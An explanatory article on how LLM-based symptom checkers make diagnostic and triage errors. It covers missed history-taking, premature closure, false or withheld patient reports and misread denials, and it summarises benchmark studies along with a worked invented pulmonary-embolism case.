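# Safety of symptom checkers built on large language models: how diagnostic errors arise and how they are tested

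## What is an LLM-based symptom checker, and what counts as an error?

A symptom checker is a program that takes a person's description of their symptoms and returns a list of possible causes, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Such programs have existed on the web and in phone apps for well over a decade. The newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time, which allows it to converse in ordinary language. A user might type that they have had a headache for three days and that light hurts their eyes, and the program replies in sentences, perhaps with a question.

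A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The triage level is the recommended urgency and place of care, from self-care at home to going to an emergency department now. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025) lists the five levels used by Sweden's national health helpline: assessment immediately, within a few hours, within 24 hours, at the next free slot in office hours, or no assessment for now.

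Most people who describe symptoms to an LLM probably do so in a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The chatbot answers what the user has typed and doesn't have to take a full medical history first. Some companies have added a health mode to their chatbots. OpenAI announced one in January 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, as a dedicated space to which users could connect their health data. Six months later the company opened it to adults across the United States and let ChatGPT draw on connected medical records and Apple Health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. It did so, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), because more than 70% of health conversations among early users had taken place outside the dedicated space. The health mode is therefore no longer clearly separate from the general chatbot. A purpose-built interview agent,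 by contrast, questions the user about the symptoms before it offers a differential diagnosis. Most versions of the experimental agent that Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested through the Fitbit app in *SymptomAI* worked this way.

In a May 2026 poll by the health-policy organization KFF (2026), 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. That figure covers every kind of health question. The Pew Research Center asked specifically about symptoms, and Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 25% of US adults ever use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Overall, 34% use chatbots for at least one of the eight health reasons in the survey. That share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among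 those 65 and over, the group most likely to have a heart attack or a stroke.

In July 2026, OpenAI counted more than 300 million users worldwide asking health-related questions each week. In January, the company had put the number at one in four of its more than 800 million regular users, and the daily number at more than 40 million, in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Only a minority of these conversations are symptom checks in the sense used here, since people also ask about lab results, insurance or diet. Breda and colleagues cite an analysis in which close to 20% of health-related chats involved assessing symptoms or discussing a condition.

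### The older checkers

Before LLMs, symptom checkers were essentially questionnaires that used rules or probabilities to interpret the answers. In a rule-based checker, such as the one most Swedish regions use alongside their helpline, the patient picks a main complaint and answers a series of questions. Each answer determines the next question, and fixed rules turn the answers into an urgency level, so the same answers always give the same advice. Probabilistic checkers rank conditions by how likely they are. *Diagnostic Performance of an App-Based Symptom Checker in Mental Disorders* gives the typical wording of a result, that 7 out of 10 people with these symptoms turned out to have a given condition. The questions are mostly closed. One of the eight checkers in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* had an average of 43 questions per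 case, each with the options yes, no and "I don't know".

These tools were also widely used. An editorial by Wyatt (2015) was titled *Fifty million people use computerised self triage*, and it accompanied the first broad audit of them. In that audit, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) ran 45 written patient cases through 23 free checkers. A third of the cases were emergencies, a third called for ordinary medical care and a third for self-care. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in the first 20 in 58%. These figures measure top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. Physicians did much better on nearly the same cases. The systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* gives their top-1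 accuracy as 72% and their top-3 accuracy as 84%, compared with a top-3 accuracy of 51% for the checkers.

The checkers gave appropriate advice about urgency in 57% of evaluations. They were right in 80% of emergencies but in only 33% of cases where self-care would have been enough. When they were wrong, they usually sent people to a doctor unnecessarily. *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (Medical Xpress, 2015) described the programs as roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines of primary care practices and better than searching the internet.

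*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 checkers and showed little change from seven years earlier. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 19% to 38% across studies, top-3 accuracy from 33% to 58%, and triage accuracy from 49% to 90%. Results also varied widely for the WebMD checker, which eight of the studies tested. It put the right diagnosis first in 3% of cases in one group of patients and in 53% of another study's written cases. In a study of eye conditions, triage advice was right for 39% of emergencies and 88% of other cases, so the tendency toward caution was not universal. A single accuracy figure for symptom checkers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which conditions were tested.

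None of these numbers describes an LLM, but they provide a baseline, and researchers still score the new systems in much the same way. A questionnaire stores each answer in its own field, and an engineer can look up which rule produced which advice. An ordinary chatbot keeps only a record of the conversation, while a single model picks the questions, keeps track of the answers, ranks the conditions and words the advice. The model may also reply differently to the same message on another day.

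### Five places where an error can enter

The patient describes their symptoms, and the checker asks questions, records which symptoms are present or absent, ranks possible diagnoses, and advises how urgently to seek care. The patient then acts on that advice, which depends on all the earlier steps. An invented case shows how these steps connect.

A 46-year-old woman had a knee operation twelve days ago. Since this morning she has had a sharp pain in the right side of her chest when she breathes in. She gets out of breath on stairs, and the calf below the operated knee is sore and swollen. Together, these suggest a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs and can kill, so she needs to be in an emergency department today. Doctors call a symptom or combination of symptoms a red flag when it needs urgent assessment because it may signal a dangerous condition.

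She types, "I think I've pulled a muscle in my side, it hurts when I breathe in." She leaves out the operation and the calf because she sees no connection. This first message and the few that follow matter a great deal, since the history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses, according to older estimates cited by Breda and colleagues. Reporting symptoms accurately is also difficult, even for physicians. When Ilicki and colleagues had seven physicians play patients from written cases and enter the symptoms into the Swedish checker, they had to discard 58 of 483 trials because the physician had left out a symptom or added one. One physician reported a sudden weakness in the arm that was not in the case, and the advice changed from "within a few hours" to "immediately". The checker's logic was sound in all of the discarded trials, but the symptoms entered did not match the case.

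The chatbot can ask questions to fill in what the woman left out. It asks whether she has lifted anything heavy, has a fever or a cough, or is short of breath, but it does not ask about recent operations or her legs. Rule-based checkers can also miss relevant questions. In two of the Swedish cases, the urgency rating was too low in most trials because gaps in the medical content kept those questions from appearing.

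When asked about breathlessness, she replies, "Not really, only on the stairs," which means she is mildly breathless. The chatbot treats this as a no and says in its next message that she is not short of breath. The symptom now has the wrong assertion status, the label that marks it as present, absent, possible, past, or belonging to someone else. It has also become a pertinent negative, a symptom whose stated absence makes some diagnosis less likely. This is more serious because pertinent negatives can legitimately change the advice. For example, the national protocol in Sweden has "within a few hours" for a child with unusual thirst or frequent urination, both possible signs of diabetes. The Swedish checker was deliberately designed to give "within 24 hours" instead if the answers rule out seven other symptoms, including vomiting and confusion. A system that gives less urgent advice because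 of a "no" should therefore make sure that the patient meant no.

How far the record shifts the ranking follows from Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a diagnosis after a finding are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more often that finding occurs in people with the condition than in people without it. Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that the odds of an embolism in someone with this sort of chest pain are 1 to 50. Let the recent operation have a likelihood ratio of 4, the swollen calf 3, and breathlessness 1.5 if present and 0.5 if absent. On the true facts the odds become 1/50 × 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.36, a probability of about 26%. On the facts in the conversation, the operation and the calf contribute nothing, which amounts to multiplying by 1, and the false denial halves what is left. The odds are 1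 to 100, a probability of about 1%. (Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the findings are independent of one another within each group, which is rarely quite true.)

The arithmetic also distinguishes a missing answer from a false denial. If the chatbot had never asked about breathlessness, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 50. An LLM does not normally do this calculation, and its ranking can be wrong even when the record is complete and accurate, but the rule provides a standard for judging the ranking. Here the chatbot lists a muscle strain first, inflamed rib cartilage second, and an embolism sixth. A test of top-5 accuracy would count the case as a failure, while a test of top-10 accuracy would count it as a success.

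The checker's last step is to give advice, in this case to rest, take a painkiller, and see a doctor if the pain is no better in a week. This is under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the reference standard allows. Over-triage is advice more urgent than the standard allows. The reference standard is the answer that testers treat as correct, usually from a panel of physicians or a later diagnosis. The advice is defensible for the patient as the conversation describes her, a woman with a sore side and no trouble breathing, so the mistake was made at an earlier step. The last step can also fail by itself. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) describes a test case in which ChatGPT Health described the danger of early respiratory failure and still advised waiting. In the woman's case, whether the advice does harm depends on whether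 she follows it, and she stays at home. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* cites a study of nearly 500 users of a checker, in which three in four followed the recommendation, whatever its urgency.

An early error carries forward when no later step catches it, and here two steps could have. Asking about surgery in the past month would have moved the embolism back up the list, and so would reconsidering the phrase "only on the stairs".

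### Errors that hurt and errors that do not

If the chatbot instead ranked pneumonia first, omitted embolism, and told the woman to go to an emergency department immediately, its differential would be wrong, but a scan would find the clot and the mistake would not harm her. If it ranked embolism second but suggested an appointment later in the week, she could die from following that advice, even though the answer would count as correct on top-3 accuracy.

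This is why Wallace and colleagues argue that accurate triage advice matters more than accurate diagnosis. Clinicians themselves usually need laboratory tests or imaging to establish conditions such as HIV or cancer, so they consider it unrealistic to expect a program to identify these from a conversation. They also think unsafe advice is more likely to cause harm when the list of possible diagnoses is wrong too. A patient told to "see a doctor this week" has reason to doubt that advice if the list includes "embolism", but not if it lists "muscle strain" instead.

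A measure that counts only under-triage as an error can reward over-triage. Ilicki and colleagues define accuracy as the share of trials that end at exactly the right urgency level, and safety as the share that end at that level or higher. Their checker scored 91% for accuracy and 94% for safety, but a program that sent every user to hospital would score 100% for safety. On the cases used by Semigran and colleagues, which were evenly divided among urgency levels, that program would get every emergency right but score only about 33% overall, the same as the worst of the 23 real checkers. Over-triage also harms patients, though less visibly, because it fills emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home and makes those who need urgent care wait longer. Triage results are hard to interpret unless studies report under-triage and over-triage rates separately, and report emergencies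 separately from other cases.

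## How do symptoms get missed in the conversation?

The woman with the blood clot never mentioned her sore calf, and the chatbot never asked about her legs. A checker can miss a symptom because it doesn't ask about it or because it gives its answer too early. The patient may also withhold a fact or not know that it matters. Even if the patient mentions a symptom, the model may lose track of it many messages later. These failures need different fixes, but a final accuracy score doesn't show which of them occurred.

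Most of the evidence comes from simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play a patient from a fixed case file. Researchers can run thousands of interviews with the same facts each time, which lets them compare one questioner with another. These interviews are weaker evidence of how real people answer.

### Relevant questions that miss the point

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of an interview with a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. The true diagnosis is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. In one version, the model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient confirms these symptoms, and the model gets the diagnosis right. In the other, it asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and settles on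 a tension headache. These questions are reasonable for a headache, but they can only confirm the harmless explanation the model started with, a pattern called anchoring.

The two interviews are illustrations, since Chouayfati and colleagues built a dataset and a set of measures but left the testing of models to later work. Their measures include a way for a program to check whether a model asked enough relevant questions to support its diagnosis. Each question about a symptom of the true disease scores between 0.1, if very few patients with the disease have that symptom, and 1.0, if all of them do. A correct diagnosis counts as reliable only when the total passes a threshold, so a lucky guess gets no credit. Diagnosing before the threshold counts as premature closure. One weakness is that the scores reflect only how common a symptom is among people with the disease, whereas a likelihood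 ratio also accounts for how common it is among people without it. Headache is common in both giant cell arteritis and tension headache, so a question about it scores well but does little to distinguish them. A question about jaw pain on chewing scores lower because fewer patients with giant cell arteritis have it, even though it is much stronger evidence of the disease.

Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, measured how real models do. They turned 1,387 exam cases into interviews with a simulated patient and had fifteen models play the doctor for up to 20 turns. A language model acting as judge rated about 90–99% of the questions relevant. Yet the models drew out only 10–37% of the information in the case records, and their accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than when they received the whole record at once. The best of them, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 72% to 42%. The researchers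 also went through 943 wrong diagnoses from three of the models. In 30% of them the model had never asked the few questions that would have decided the case, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying down. In 40% it had hedged even after hearing enough. (One error could count under both headings.)

Models are especially likely to miss past medical history, such as the woman's knee operation. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care. Twelve models interviewed them as if in an outpatient clinic, one question at a time, for at most 15 turns. The rate at which models left out past medical history ranged from 62% to 95%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 93%, although it also had the highest score for interviewing skill, 4.99 out of 5. That score penalizes repetitive, confusing,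 leading or aggressive questions, so a model can get nearly full marks while leaving out past medical history.

### When is an interview long enough?

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models answer when they should ask, abstain or refer the person elsewhere. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions, and five leading models still picked a wrong option 53–82% of the time. The exam format all but requires a choice, so this probably overstates the problem for a chatbot. In open-ended tests, which are closer to ordinary use, the models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 health questions, and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to trip them up.

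In the interviews run by Mohamed and colleagues, the models stopped before the 20-turn limit in 45% to nearly 100% of cases. Longer interviews would not necessarily have helped. When the researchers varied the limit, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns because the extra questions were mostly similar to earlier ones. On 60 hard cases, three resident physicians got 48% right in about 7 turns on average, while five models got 27% right in about 12. The model that stopped soonest, after about five turns, got only 25% right. Newer models have since replaced those five, and the gap with physicians may have narrowed. The number of turns doesn't show whether a deciding question is still open, which is what matters.

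Niu and colleagues tried to judge directly whether each conversation drew out enough evidence for a diagnosis. They had GPT-5 read it alongside the patient's reference diagnoses and label it sufficient if it contained enough evidence for at least one of them. Depending on the model tested, 298 to 332 of 442 consultations were labelled sufficient. The remaining quarter to a third lacked the evidence to reach any of the reference diagnoses, however well the model reasoned.

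In the 190 cases where all twelve models had gathered enough evidence, scores for diagnostic accuracy and reasoning were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than across all cases. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 3.81 on these cases and 3.55 overall. Because the overall scores include those 190 cases, the advantage over the other 252 is larger, at roughly 0.26 to 0.49 points. But cases in which every model finds enough evidence are probably easier, so better information doesn't explain the whole difference. Even on these cases, no model scored above 3.81. Better questioning would help, but much of the shortfall comes from how the models use facts they already have.

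### Withheld facts and false ones

Patients may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. In an experiment described by the University of Würzburg, 500 people wrote simulated reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. The reports meant for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency. They were also shorter, averaging 228 characters against 255, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*. The participants were describing illnesses they didn't have, so the size of the effect in sick people is uncertain.

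A symptom checker can also ask questions in a way that makes them hard to answer. Breda and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a real user typed only "Fatigue". The agent replied with a list of questions about duration, severity, pattern and other symptoms. The user answered "Headache", and the agent sent another list of questions about that. The user then returned to the fatigue, which had lasted about a year, and the agent ended with a broad list of possible causes and advice to see a professional. The user's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The possible causes included thyroid disorders, but the agent had not asked anything that would single them out, such as whether the user often felt cold.

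*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the effects of different patient behaviours. It uses 85 of 107 cases written for practical medical exams, keeping only those that at least one model could diagnose by questioning a cooperative patient. Each case contains 8 to 16 facts that a patient could report. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patient from a script written for that case.

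The scripts varied five traits: the patient's consistency, understanding of the illness, clarity of speech, openness and attitude. Each trait had one cooperative setting and two difficult ones, which gave ten difficult patients. Six more patients combined two behaviours and one cooperated fully, making 17 in all. Five leading models of the time interviewed all 17 versions of each of the 85 cases, in 7,225 dialogues. A model could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name a diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for the cooperative patient and four of the difficult ones.

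| Patient's behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 82.4 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 90.6 | 69.4 |
| Speaks incoherently | 81.2 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| Withholds facts | 74.1 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 76.5 | 63.5 |
| Denies real findings | 71.8 | 69.4 | 55.3 | 83.5 | 62.4 |
| Invents symptoms | 63.5 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 60.0 | 49.4 |

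When patients invented symptoms, accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points. This was the only single behaviour that had a statistically significant effect on all five models. When patients withheld information, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. Incoherent speech had little effect, and three models did slightly better with it, perhaps because the rambling patients revealed extra facts.

That last result needs careful interpretation, because these patients were unclear but did not give less information. Mohamed and colleagues changed how patients described the same facts, and accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the least and the most educated patient. In one heart failure case, a patient who talked about eating too much salt led the model towards stomach complaints. When the patient instead mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked the right question. Unclear wording seems to do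 harm when it obscures the detail that points to the diagnosis.

Withheld and invented symptoms affect a diagnosis differently, which follows from Bayes' rule. A withheld fact leaves the odds unchanged, and the right question can still reveal it. In one case, a patient with haemophilia hides bruises, swollen joints and a family history of bleeding, and the models diagnose ordinary bleeding after a tooth extraction. That diagnosis fits what the patient told them, and one more answer could change it. An invented symptom multiplies the odds of a wrong diagnosis, and any further questions go to the person who invented it. When patients made things up, the models still collected most of the true facts. The share they learned fell by only 6 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by 22.

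Models that held longer interviews lost less information when patients withheld facts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek averaged 17 to 18 turns with cooperative patients, while Claude and Gemini averaged 9 to 11. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost 12 to 14 percentage points of the available information, and Claude and Gemini lost 16 to 18. When patients invented symptoms, the false information misled the models in 22–32% of dialogues regardless of interview length, though two judges agreed only moderately on when a model had been misled. The models differ in more than how many questions they ask, and no one tested the effect of making the same model ask more. The patients were also scripted to reveal a withheld fact once the doctor asked about it directly, explained why it mattered and reassured them, so the recovery of withheld facts was partly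 built into the experiment.

In one case, a question about medicines led to the right diagnosis despite the patient's false story. The patient has neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a life-threatening reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. In the version that combines denial with invention, the patient complains of a pounding headache, a neck that hurts when looking down, and watery diarrhoea. Together with the fever, the headache and painful neck suggest meningitis, which four of the five models diagnosed. Asking how bad the headache was would only have produced more invented detail. Claude asked about medicines, learned that the patient was taking the antipsychotic haloperidol, and diagnosed the syndrome correctly. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medicines.

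Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can't make up for false information and that a system needs outside checks, such as an examination, laboratory results or health records. The haloperidol case qualifies this slightly, because Claude's question didn't correct the false symptoms but did reveal a true fact that outweighed them, in a part of the history that the invented story didn't cover. This is a reason to ask about medicines routinely, whatever the leading diagnosis, though there may be no such fact to find. A linked medical record listing current medicines would have worked as well.

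Inventing and withholding together did more damage than their separate effects predict. If two behaviours act independently, the expected accuracy is

expected accuracy = accuracy with A × accuracy with B / accuracy with a cooperative patient

Averaged over the five models, inventing and withholding should then give 56.5% × 68.9% / 78.8%, or about 49%, but the actual figure was 40%. For denying and withholding, the same calculation gives 60%, which matches the models' score. A case of harmless positional vertigo shows why invention is different. All five models diagnosed it when the patient only invented or only withheld. When the patient did both, four diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The patient had withheld that the attack lasted three minutes and came on with a change of position, facts that would have contradicted the invention.

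How much of this applies to symptom checkers depends on how often people give false accounts. People who consult a checker about their own health have little reason to invent symptoms, and the milder behaviours lowered scores much less, by about 3 points on average for an occasional contradiction and about 6 for a partial misunderstanding of the illness. Honest mistakes are common, though. *Listening to Patients* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found misreports in 16.9% of the dialogues in a public collection of medical conversations. In its example, a patient having a heart attack describes the chest pain as abdominal pain, which a chatbot might mistake for stomach flu.

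### Facts lost along the way

A model may also lose track of something the patient said clearly. *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in long medical conversations, includes a patient whose earlier history records diarrhoea 7 to 8 times and who later reports it 3 to 4 times a day. The model should ask which figure is right, but if it has lost the earlier one, it will work with the milder one.

It is less clear how often this happens. In *MedKGEval* (2025), both diagnosis and history-taking tended to get worse as conversations got longer, but difficult cases also tend to take more turns. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and difficulty by using follow-up questions from real patients and replacing all the earlier replies in each conversation with verified answers from physicians. If the models' own earlier mistakes were causing the decline, this should have helped.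 It didn't, and three of the five models did worse, so most of the decline came from the follow-up questions being harder. However, the experiment tested how models answer patients' questions and left the patients' own words in place, so it doesn't rule out that a model loses track of a symptom during an interview.

A model that asks for information the patient has already given has probably lost track of it, so repeated questions are a rough sign of forgetting. In the consultations of Niu and colleagues, the rate of repeated questions was 52% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and only 1% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 failed to ask about past medical history at a rate of 93%. For the stronger models, failing to ask therefore looks like a much bigger problem than forgetting. Models can also fail to use a fact that is still in the conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026)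 reports that in emergency triage, models stuck to the patient's first complaint and did not take later information into account.

### Possible remedies

The best-tested remedy is for the system to lead the interview. In the Fitbit trial by Breda and colleagues, a fixed list of questions, a flexible list and free questioning all produced more accurate diagnoses than letting the user lead, with no clear difference between lists and free questioning. A fixed list guarantees only that the topics on it come up. The one in this trial covers existing conditions and risk factors but mentions medicines only as something that might make the symptoms better or worse, so it could easily have missed the haloperidol.

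A model that asks questions freely can follow up an unexpected answer, but it can also anchor on an early guess. *DocCHA* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model lists the relevant parts of a medical history, checks which ones the conversation hasn't covered, and asks about those. The model chooses those parts based on a preliminary diagnosis, so a wrong first guess could still leave the important part off the list.

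A minimum number of turns is simpler to enforce, but there is little medical evidence for it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tests such a rule on logic problems by rejecting any answer a model gives before making a set number of queries. The model still chooses what to ask, so it can meet the minimum with useless questions. Breda and colleagues describe some of their agents as having a minimum number of turns, but most of the printed instructions set a maximum of six, so their trial provides little evidence about minimums. There is better evidence for telling the model to be careful. Handler and colleagues found that safety instructions reduced premature closure in all five models but did not eliminate it.

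To keep facts from getting lost, *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) gives a psychiatric interviewing agent a private notepad, where it records evidence, topics covered and unresolved issues, and plans its next one to three questions. An entry such as "not sure about family history" would stay open until the agent returned to it. Models rarely return to such answers unprompted. In the consultations of Niu and colleagues, every model failed to follow up a "don't know" or "not sure" within three turns about 90% of the time or more.

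Qin and colleagues tested a program that tries to catch misreports by linking the medical terms in a conversation into a network, based on how often they occur together in other consultations. When a new term has no link to the others, or a denial splits the network, the program asks a clarifying question. On one set of dialogues, the combined score on five quality ratings rose slightly, from 19.93 for GPT-4 alone to 20.33, but the ratings measure the quality of replies rather than the accuracy of diagnoses. The method would also have trouble detecting a false but consistent story. Fever, headache and a stiff neck often occur together, so the program would probably not have questioned the invented meningitis.

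The remedy that best fits the woman's case is an explicit check for red flags that nobody has asked about. Before giving advice, the system would compare the conversation with a list of warning signs for the main complaint and ask about any that had not come up. For chest pain on breathing in, the list would include recent surgery and a swollen leg. *MedConsultBench* (2026) classifies red-flag screening as a separate category of question, so researchers can count how often a model does it. Good evidence that a compulsory check reduces missed emergencies is still lacking. The check would also work only if the system understood the answers. If it took "Not really, only on the stairs" as a no, it would record breathlessness as absent and ask nothing more about it.

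## Why do models misread what a patient says they do not have?

The woman with the blood clot both denied and described a symptom when she replied "Not really, only on the stairs". People deny symptoms in many ways, and few are as clear as a plain "no". The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | What the patient types | Correct record | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain denial | "I haven't got a fever" | Fever absent | Fever present |
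| Denial with limited scope | "No fever or cough, but some chills" | Fever and cough absent, chills present | Chills absent as well |
| Double negation | "I'm never without a headache" | Headache present all the time | Headache absent |
| No longer | "The chest pain isn't there any more" | Chest pain in the recent past | No chest pain |
| Someone else | "My sister had a blood clot, I haven't" | Clot in a sister, none in the patient | Clot in the patient |
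| Only in some conditions | "Not really, only on the stairs" | Breathless on exertion | Not breathless |
| Silence | Nothing about swollen legs | Unknown | Swelling absent |

In linguistics, the scope of a negation is the part of the text it applies to. In the second example, the scope includes fever and cough and ends at "but". Scope can also extend across messages. If a chatbot asks about fever, cough and chest pain at once and the user types "no", the "no" may apply to all three or only the last.

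When a patient says "not any more", recording the symptom as "absent" is accurate at that moment but risky. Chest pain that has stopped, or arm weakness that passed after ten minutes, can still be the warning sign of a heart attack or a stroke. A blood clot in a close relative, such as a sister, raises the patient's own risk, so the system has to record the clot and attribute it to the right person. Silence about a symptom is the hardest case to check, because there are no words to go back to and every conversation leaves hundreds of symptoms unmentioned.

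In all of these cases, the system misinterprets what the patient meant. Patients can also deny symptoms they have, as in the simulated interviews of Luo and colleagues, so a system can record their answers perfectly and still have the wrong information about their symptoms.

### What a reversed denial does to the odds

When a patient denies a symptom, the system must detect the denial by giving the symptom the right assertion status, "absent". It must then lower the probability of each diagnosis that the symptom would have supported, by the amount Bayes' rule gives.

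In an illustrative example, a condition has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A symptom occurs in 60% of people with the condition and 20% of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is 3 if present (60/20) and 0.5 if absent (40/80).

symptom present: 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%

symptom unknown: 1/9, a probability of 10%

symptom absent: 1/9 × 0.5 = 1/18, a probability of about 5%

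If the system reverses the patient's answer, it estimates a probability of 25% instead of 5%, or vice versa. The odds are then off by a factor of six, whatever the prior was. Losing the answer would put them off by a factor of three at most. When the patient's meaning is unclear, recording "unknown" therefore does less damage than guessing wrong.

Misreading a real symptom as a denial is the more obvious danger because it can hide an emergency. Misreading a denial as a symptom usually makes a system overestimate the urgency, but it can also make it underestimate it. Suppose the woman had said that her ribs were not sore to the touch. Sore ribs point to inflamed rib cartilage, which is harmless, so a system that reversed her denial would have one more reason to rank the embolism low.

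A system can also detect a denial correctly and then fail to use it. In the example, the condition's probability would stay at 10% when it should have dropped to 5%. Or it can give a denial too much weight. If 20% of people with a condition have some symptom, and 5% of people without the condition do, the symptom's presence multiplies the odds of the condition by 4, but its absence lowers them by only about 16%. A patient who denies a rare warning sign should therefore be only slightly reassured.

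### Why "not" can have too little effect

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how negation fails inside a language model in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would correctly answer the second. The questions came from six existing tests of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and image understanding. They counted only cases in which a model answered the ordinary question correctly, so ignorance can't explain the failures. The eight models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of these cases, with rates of about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

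The more confident the model was in its original answer, such as Madrid for the capital of Spain, the more often it repeated that answer when it should have ruled it out. One might expect greater confidence to make the answer easier to rule out.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside four open models. Research suggests that human readers first bring the original meaning to mind, then use it to decide what to exclude. In the models, the word "not" instead weakened the components that retrieve the original answer (Madrid), strengthened those that retrieve the general category (a city), and boosted a default member of that category (Paris). Nothing in this process reliably checks that the new answer differs from the old one. If the original answer has enough support, the suppression is too weak and the model answers Madrid anyway. The model can also give the answer it should exclude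 when that answer is the category's default.

Interventions in one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, support this account. One component that helps retrieve the original answer normally directs over a third of its attention to the key words, such as "Spain". With the negation added, that share fell to 9% in the cases where the model changed its answer, but only to 17% where it repeated the original one. So the negation affected the model in the failed cases too, but not strongly enough to change the answer. Doubling the boost to alternative answers eliminated about four in ten of the failures.

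They also trained the same model to shift its preferences further when its original answer was more confident. On the kind of question used for training, it then repeated its original answer in about 3% of cases instead of 42%. On the other five kinds, it did so in 15% instead of 53%. Its general ability barely changed.

The test involved no patients, symptoms or diagnoses, and it used questions people rarely ask, such as what is not the capital of Spain, so its failure rates can't be applied to symptom checkers. The pattern may still carry over. Suppose someone describes a burning pain behind the breastbone after meals, which sounds like acid reflux, and adds that lying down doesn't make it worse. If the mechanism works the same way here, that denial would have the least effect when reflux already looks most likely, so it would do little to correct a confident wrong guess.

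### Detecting denials in clinical notes

Computers can label most negations in medical text correctly. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems on a standard collection of hospital notes, in which each medical problem is labelled as one of the following: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or belonging to someone else. Performance on each label was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a system misses true cases and when it flags false ones. On "absent", a small language model trained for the task scored 0.975 and GPT-4o scored 0.891. NegEx, a set of hand-written rules from 2001, scored 0.897, although the researchers could score it on only about three-quarters of the denials. On "someone else", the trained model scored 0.943 and GPT-4o scored 0.805.

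The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of software, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the results make it unlikely that language models can't recognize when a patient denies a symptom.

These scores are consistent with the high failure rates on negated questions because the tasks differ. In the hospital-note test, the model only has to assign a label, whereas in the negated questions it has to change its answer because of the negation. The second task is closer to what a symptom checker must do when a patient says they don't have a relevant symptom. A model could label the notes well and still give a symptom's absence too little weight when it lists possible diagnoses. This is an inference, since no one has yet run both tests on the same models.

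Hospital notes are also easier to read than patients' messages. Clinicians write in set phrases such as "patient denies nausea", while patients write "not really" or "no more than usual". The label "conditional" fits the woman's answer exactly. Kocaman and colleagues' example of it is a man who gets short of breath with one flight of stairs. Only 148 of the 12,592 test items have this label, and the best score on it was 0.60. The researchers did not score the trained model or GPT-4o on it separately. Because the label is rare, poor performance on it would hardly affect the overall accuracy, which was 90% for GPT-4o and 96% for the trained model.

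### Errors after the denial has been read

Many medical systems run several programs in sequence. One extracts the symptoms, another translates them into standard terms, a third looks up relevant facts, and a language model writes the answer. Even if the first program correctly records that the patient denies a symptom, a later one can lose or reverse that denial.

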